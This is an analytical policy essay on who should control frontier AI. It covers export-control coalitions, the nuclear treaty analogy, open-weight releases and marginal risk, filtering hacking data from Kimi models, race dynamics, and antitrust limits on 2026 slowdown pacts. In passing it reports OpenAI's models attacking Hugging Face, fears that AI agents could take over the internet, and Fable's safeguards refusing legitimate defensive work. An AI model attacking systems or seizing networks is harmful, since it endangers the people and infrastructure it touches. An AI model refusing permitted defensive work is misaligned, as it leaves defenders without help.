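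An American-led coalition already exists, though its members did not have to be democracies. On November 15 the United States and nine other participants in a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories include Japan, India and Britain, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to jointly protect sensitive technologies. The declaration does not create binding export controls or a common list of restricted technologies, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times.

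Membership did not guarantee a supply of chips either. Singapore signed the declaration, but a US rule issued the same month affects it too. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the rule requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there might pass the chips on.

Chinese state media attack the declaration as an "exclusive small circle" (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)). China has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry that some states will be permanently excluded does not depend on China's motives. Amodei's coalition is formally open to new members, but existing members would judge whether applicants met their standards, and they would need new members less as their lead grew. Meanwhile,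 a country without chips would fall further behind. Its citizens would suffer much of the harm, even if they had never chosen the government that kept them out.

### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has divided countries in this way since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All members, including the nuclear-weapon states, must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

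The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that non-nuclear members keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. These states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and install seals and cameras. The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. After Iraq concealed a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency introduced a stricter, voluntary protocol in 1997.

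Non-nuclear states complain that they kept their side of the bargain and the five did not. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. The treaty does not require them to open those arsenals to inspectors. In 2008 the main exporting countries allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested weapons and never joined the treaty. States that had given up the bomb to qualify for that trade could reasonably feel cheated. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the five has joined it.

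Nearly every country has nevertheless stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because each is safer if its neighbours have no nuclear weapons. Countries without frontier AI might accept limits for a similar reason, since AI-assisted attacks threaten them too. But they would probably want better terms, having seen how the nuclear treaty has worked over half a century.

| Complaint about the nuclear bargain | What an AI bargain would have to offer |
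|---|---|
| A test before 1967 decides who belongs to the top class | Published standards that any country can meet, with an outside body to judge applications |
| Disarmament has no deadline | Dates or capability tests that trigger wider access |
| Inspectors check the have-nots and not the arsenals of the five | Inspection of the leading developers' in-house and military use |
| Suppliers can withhold civilian technology | Guaranteed access to safe versions, early help for defenders, and notice and reasons before a cutoff |

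In exchange, countries without frontier developers might agree not to build or publish models above a certain level of danger, and to let inspectors into their large data centres.

Guaranteed access would be the hardest promise to keep. The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI equivalent would be a copy of a frontier model that an international body could run for countries cut off for reasons other than misuse. The developer and its government would have to give up the power to switch that copy off, and thieves would have another place to steal the weights from.

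The comparison also fails on technical grounds. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference between civilian and military material. The closest equivalent in AI is the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos, but a jailbreak can defeat those, and Anthropic can change them at any time.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the nuclear treaty and negotiated its main terms. AI has no comparable political support so far. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like a body similar to the IAEA for AI, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, but neither the United States nor China signed the September call he helped write.

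An AI bargain would also go out of date much faster. A reactor delivered in 1970 could produce electricity for decades, whereas a country promised today's best model could be years behind by 2030. The promise would have to cover later models too, before anyone knew what they could do.

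## Would openly released models spread power, and at what risk?

A country, hospital or small software company that has downloaded a capable open-weight model does not have to rely on a foreign government's promise of access. Supporters of open release see it as the main alternative to restriction, because whoever controls access has little power over people who already have a copy. Opponents reply that some of those people will be criminals and that nobody can take the copies back. The amount of power a release spreads depends on what people can do with the weights alone. Its added danger depends on how much more harm attackers can do with the model than they could before.

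### What people can do with the weights

The first benefit is privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to the developer. Users can also change the model. In August 2025, AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can adapt open models to languages that commercial developers neglect. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

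Researchers can look inside an open-weight model, as they must for some studies of how models reach their answers. They can also check the developer's claims about the model's safety, though they can't examine the training data if the developer withholds it.

Owning a copy of a model also protects users from being refused or cut off. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but Fable's safeguards could not identify the work as defensive and hindered it. The company switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", its head of machine learning told CNBC in a report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a reason to tell this story, but the problem was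 real. Getting approval for fewer refusals in advance might have solved it, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply.

### What the weights leave out

Large models need a lot of hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights would take 20 of them. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. Once the weights were public, companies with spare capacity could run the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve.

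The licence may also limit what those companies do. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is free to use and modify, but a company that offers it as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* adds that very popular products must display the model's name.

Users of an openly released model can train it further, but they lack the developer's data, staff and data centres, which they would need to build the next one. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, or China's proposed export rules barred it from doing so, people would still have K3.1 Pro, but it would fall behind newer models.

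In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that openness can make AI more transparent and easier to reuse and extend. But they argue that a few large companies still control the computing power, much of the data and the main routes to customers, and can profit from what outsiders build. For example, Meta created PyTorch, a free set of tools that much of the field uses to build models, so work that outsiders do with it fits easily into Meta's own systems. The researchers also warn that companies use the good name of open source to argue against regulation.

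Computing power for AI is concentrated in a few countries. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. Gomes nevertheless favours open weights, because a country without such chips can still run a smaller model on ordinary servers.

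Open weights can still shift power even though, as Widder and colleagues rightly argue, they do not break up the ownership of data centres. If ten companies can host the same model, a customer dropped by one can go to another. Competition also holds down prices for people who never download a model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a quarter of Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2.

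Open models can also limit how long a developer has a capability to itself. Recent ones performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to UK government figures in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*. But these figures compare released models, so a developer that uses a model in-house for six months before release has a longer lead than the figures show.

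### The July 2026 open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Two days earlier, more than 200 startups had written to the government to oppose a ban on Chinese models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the administration was reportedly reviving plans for such a ban. The July 24 letter does not mention China.

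Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that closed models are not inherently safe either, since they can be stolen and can fail without outsiders noticing. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

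The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. By August 3 there were more than 270, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

Many of them would make money from open models. Nvidia gains when models are free because customers still need chips to run them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out those chips. Startups can spend less on building their products, which also benefits their investors. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that the letter asks for public money to build markets for technology that private companies own.

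OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Signing required little of them, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model. OpenAI had already released an open model, GPT-OSS, in 2025, partly because it was less capable than the company's closed ones. But OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, was openly hostile to the idea, and wrote in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

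Anthropic has a commercial reason not to sign the letter, since cheap open models compete with Claude. The companies' interests therefore explain who signed, but they are a weaker guide to who is right. Judging the letter's claim about security requires evidence of what an open model adds to an attacker's existing tools.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a way to assess it. An assessor first names a specific threat, such as phishing, and finds out how easily people can carry it out without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor then asks how much risk an open model adds, how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the answer rests on. The paper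 applies this framework to earlier studies of misuse and finds that most left out part of the comparison. For instance, a study might show that a model gives dangerous biological information but not check whether a search engine gives it too.

Suppose ten attackers each have a 0.5% chance per year of a catastrophic success with the tools they already have. The chance of at least one success is 4.9%. If a newly released model raises each attacker's chance to 0.6%, the total rises to 5.8%, so the marginal risk is about 0.9 percentage points. But if the model is also easy enough to use that ten more attackers join them, each with the same 0.6% chance, the total is 11.3%. Someone who compared only the models' capabilities would miss most of that increase.

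Judging releases by their marginal risk can also make a series of them look safer than it is, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply that chance by about 2.6. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend in risk as well as each model.

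The risk that an open model appears to add also depends on which model it is compared with. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models, which the public cannot do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 seems to add very little when compared with closed models without safeguards, but for a criminal without special access, the relevant comparison is with a closed model that often refuses.

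### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking data

Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, but tried to make the model less dangerous by removing hacking-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning practice tasks, while keeping general coding. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

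Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | Public |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Public |
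| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | Not released |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without filtering, it would have beaten K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and filtering reduced that lead by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

K3.1 Pro's marginal risk looks large compared with K3, but an attacker who can already run DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would gain little from it, at least on this test. The unfiltered version would have been the strongest of the four, so the cuts kept Moonshot from setting a new record for open models. The government test of K3 showed which steps of an attack the model could complete. A similar breakdown for K3.1 Pro would be more useful than an overall percentage, which can hide what matters most to an attacker.

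Hacking is hard to remove from a model because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Someone who understands how a program handles memory can use that knowledge to repair it or break into it. Still, there is some evidence that missing training data can weaken a model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This explanation depends on an American official's allegation that Moonshot copied from Anthropic's model.

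Filtering does have an advantage over refusals, which an attacker can undo with a small number of training examples. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences, because models that never learned dangerous material in initial training resist later attempts to teach it. K3.1 Pro may not have this protection. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so it may have kept whatever K3 knew. The scores also do not show how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore with further training.

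Filtering may be better suited to biology, because a model can be useful for most purposes without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. It would still deprive some legitimate biologists of a useful tool, and a user could give the model the missing information in a prompt or let it search for documents.

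### The case for resilience

Filtering, safeguards and restricted access are meant to keep a capability away from attackers. If another developer soon publishes a model with the same capability, these measures only delay its spread. The resilience argument is that societies should put most of their effort into defences that work whatever model an attacker has.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request for a phishing email can look like a request for a marketing email, and the harm depends on the link in the email and who receives it. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to catch phishing. They also warn, as in their case against licensing, that dependence on a few developers would make the world more fragile.

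Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, especially those that do not need a central authority. His examples include better ventilation against airborne diseases and software whose correctness a computer can prove. Ventilation protects people from both natural and engineered viruses, and nobody has to decide who can be trusted with it.

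The Stimson Center applied the argument to Mythos in June 2026. It criticised the government for focusing on who could use the model while proposing to cut $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency. It recommended spending on faster patching and on tools that recognise an attack by its behaviour, even when the flaw it exploits is unknown. It also warned that less well-intentioned companies could use Anthropic's restrictions as a precedent.

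Stimson argues persuasively that defences have been neglected, but less persuasively that access restrictions divert resources from them. Limiting a model's users costs the government little compared with $700 million, and Project Glasswing used the restricted period to find and repair flaws. The article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Gomes argues instead that restriction may push people towards services that nobody monitors. His evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that some buyers evade controls. To show that restriction makes misuse worse overall, he would also need to count the people it stops.

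### Why resilience may not be enough

Defences take time to build, and a model can be released before they are ready. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November still had no known patch, and replacing the ventilation in schools and hospitals would take much longer than repairing software. Buterin accepts this problem. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if milder measures, such as legal liability, proved too weak. This would slow all developers together instead of leaving one with exclusive access, but it would require a degree of control over chips that does not exist today.

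Some attacks may stay easier than defence however long people prepare. An attacker needs only one way into a power company's network, while the company has to guard every way in. An engineered virus could start spreading from one infected person, but a vaccine has to reach billions. Restriction only delays the spread of a capability, but for threats like these that is a poor reason to publish it now.

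Restriction has a similar weakness, because it lasts only as long as every capable developer takes part. An American ban on publishing weights, even if it survived a First Amendment challenge, would not bind a developer in China, so its main effect would be to ensure that the leading open models were Chinese.

A release also affects some countries that are much less prepared than others. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is acceptable can depend on the resilience of the society that receives it. But a developer can't publish weights only where hospitals are well equipped and software is up to date, so a release that looks safe in Beijing or San Francisco may be dangerous for a poorer country, which had no part in the decision.

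### Between closed and open

Several proposals would give people more than hosted access without publishing the newest weights immediately. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages like this in the summer of 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then others could use it on hosted servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety tests. Tse and colleagues recommend staged releases for moderate-risk models and would suspend the release of the most dangerous ones.

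A fixed delay is simpler, but it can outlast its usefulness. Suppose a developer plans to publish weights a year after it first offers a model, and a rival publishes an equally capable model six months into that year. The first six months give defenders time to prepare. After that, attackers can use the rival's model, so the delay mostly inconveniences honest users. It would make more sense to review the date whenever comparable weights appear, and to release sooner if defenders have already repaired the important systems.

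Releasing models openly after a delay spreads the use of AI more than it spreads power over AI, because the developer always has a newer model. If progress speeds up, a one-year gap will also mean a larger difference in capability. AI Frontiers objects that a permanent gap between open and closed models would make everyone rent essential tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". Outsiders also can't count on a voluntary promise to release models. Meta championed open models for years, then suggested in 2025 that it might keep its most advanced ones to itself.

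Developers could instead let only verified researchers download the weights. Those researchers could inspect and modify the model freely, but a single leak would make it public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Letting them use the model only on the developer's servers reduces that risk, but the developer can then monitor the research and end it.

Two technical ideas might one day allow wider release. A developer could train a dangerous capability into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published weights, but researchers have shown this only in small models. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on authorised chips. Gomes favours a version of this, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body similar to the IAEA.

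| Arrangement | Who can get a copy | Who can cut off its use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Anyone | Nobody | Attackers get the model as soon as defenders do |
| Release after a delay or staged testing | Anyone, later | Nobody, once the weights are public | The developer keeps a newer model and may drop its promise |
| Download for verified researchers | Approved researchers | Nobody in practice, though the developer can withhold later versions | One leak makes the model public |
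| Filtered weights, or weights with a part left out | Anyone | Nobody | Users may restore the missing skill |
| Weights locked to authorised chips | Anyone, but only chip owners can run it | Whoever authorises the chips | Untested on frontier models, and it creates a new gatekeeper |

Özcan and colleagues would allow wider release of models whose developers have shown them to be safe. For open weights, the evidence has to cover what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and retrained it. Tse and colleagues warn that even careful tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Someone must also judge whether the evidence is good enough. If the developer does, it can always ask for more proof when it wants to keep its model closed, and settle for less when it wants to publish.

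## Is it safer to have one developer or several?

The security argument for concentration is that the more people have a dangerous model, the more likely one of them is to do harm with it. A second argument is that developers racing to build the most capable AI may skimp on safety to finish first, so having fewer competitors could lead to more caution. The strongest version of this argument supports putting all frontier development into one project. A milder version supports letting rival developers agree to slow down together.

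### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

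Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and that victory is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity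 between them increases, and rises as skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with maximum enmity and a *μ* of 2. At that value, the gap between the best and worst possible teams counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
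| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their capabilities, because they can then tell when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has reason to skimp on safety, since it can't win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the leader has to reduce its own precautions until the second team no longer gains by taking even fewer. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between the teams. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

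Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five (for *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5). Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

The model leaves out most of what critics of concentration worry about. It has one winner, and an AI that works as intended counts as a success even if its owner uses it to seize power. Its result that merging teams usually makes an accident less likely therefore doesn't show that merging is safer overall.

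### One project for a country or the world

Some people have proposed a national AI effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American attempt to hold the most capable AI alone. Others would share control among countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and includes a draft treaty, though its author no longer plans to pursue the research. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

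Governments considered something similar for nuclear energy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock.

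The Soviet Union instead wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons before setting up controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition stopped it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

An international AI project would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. American developers would want proof that China had stopped before they handed over their models, and China would have to accept inspections while the Americans still led. Baruch could offer to give up a monopoly, but several companies in at least two countries now build frontier models, so more parties would have to agree, and any one of them could gain by staying out. Baruch's plan also didn't settle who would restrain an authority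 that controlled all the world's dangerous nuclear material.

### Forethought's case for several projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of merging Western countries' AGI efforts. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the gain might be small because regulation could also slow that race and teams inside the merged project might still compete. Competition can also improve safety, since companies scrutinise one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and can win customers with safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

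Merging American developers into a single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling computing power might extend its lead, which would give it more time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. But a single project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a large lead.

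It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger reason to try. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

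Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No Western rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose the merged project's wrongdoing. The project would face no commercial pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the two would check each other less. The founders could forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies, and could let private firms compete to sell its models. But a powerful project might later ignore these policies, whereas companies with rivals must compete to survive.

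Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It expects the design of the projects to matter more than their number. For instance, a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, and leave private companies to adapt and sell the models. Or several developers could continue, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

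The guess depends on how one ranks the dangers. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks it is 50%, and that only a merger would stop developers from racing, could accept their account of how power concentrates and still prefer one project. Their argument about access has also weakened since 2024. They expected competition to push companies to sell their best models, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both have significantly more capable models in-house than the ones they sell.

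They also reject the claim that the industry will end up with a single developer anyway. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and still cover their costs. A government could keep the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

### One holder or five

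Suppose that any developer holding a very powerful model has a 2% chance of abusing it. With five independent holders, the chance that at least one abuses its model is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. By this measure, one holder is much safer than five.

Five holders can be safer than one, even if they commit more abuses on average, because they can limit the damage each abuse does. Suppose an abuse does one unit of damage when four other holders can resist it and ten units when nobody can. A single holder commits 0.02 abuses on average, so the expected damage is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. Five holders commit 0.1 abuses on average, so the expected damage is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Five holders are safer whenever unopposed abuse is more than five times as harmful as opposed abuse.

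| Assumption | Expected damage, one holder | Expected damage, five holders |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unopposed abuse is only three times as harmful | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| All five abuse their models together or not at all, and do ten units in total | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Racing doubles each competitor's chance of abuse | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Racing adds a 2% chance of an accident that does ten units | 0.20 | 0.30 |

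The advantage of having five holders disappears if they act as one. Real developers are partly independent. They have different executives and employees, but they answer to the same US government, which could order them all to do the same thing. Some also share investors or partners with their rivals. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, notes that Microsoft, which develops its own models, owns about 27% of OpenAI. Five companies in one country may therefore protect the public less than three companies in three countries.

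Racing can reverse the result by making accidents slightly more likely. An extra 1% chance of a ten-unit accident would cancel the benefit of having five holders. For a 100-unit accident, an extra 0.1% would be enough. Nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely, so the example can't settle how many developers there should be. But it shows why people who mainly fear accidents tend to want fewer developers, while people who mainly fear abuse tend to want more.

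### The 2026 attempts to slow down

An agreement to slow down could in principle reduce racing and still leave several developers. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each would be better off if all cooperated, but any that cooperated alone would be worse off.

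More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

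On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

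He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step could involve checkpoints. If a model could exploit software flaws at a certain rate, for example, it would have to meet set safety standards before its developer continued developing it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that companies might also limit computing power, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

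*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that the first step could be dangerous, because evaluators who reveal how close the competitors are could intensify the race. But companies can't trust an agreement that nobody checks, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes agreement harder. Evaluators could reduce the danger by reporting on a company's precautions and keeping its capabilities confidential.

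Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Governments were less willing. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A voluntary White House accord followed on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

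In November Amodei wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He is relying on a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful leader's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also encourages those rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

### Antitrust and joint control

American antitrust law could forbid the agreement Amodei wants. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could look exactly like an agreement to limit output.

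A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

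Felstead finds that stronger commitments to pause carry more legal risk. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to expect rivals to follow. A formal agreement with verification and penalties would work better, but the verification and penalties would help prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output. Companies could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and trigger pauses. This is easier to defend legally, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

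On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. After Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. But they would have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that they worked together on safety.

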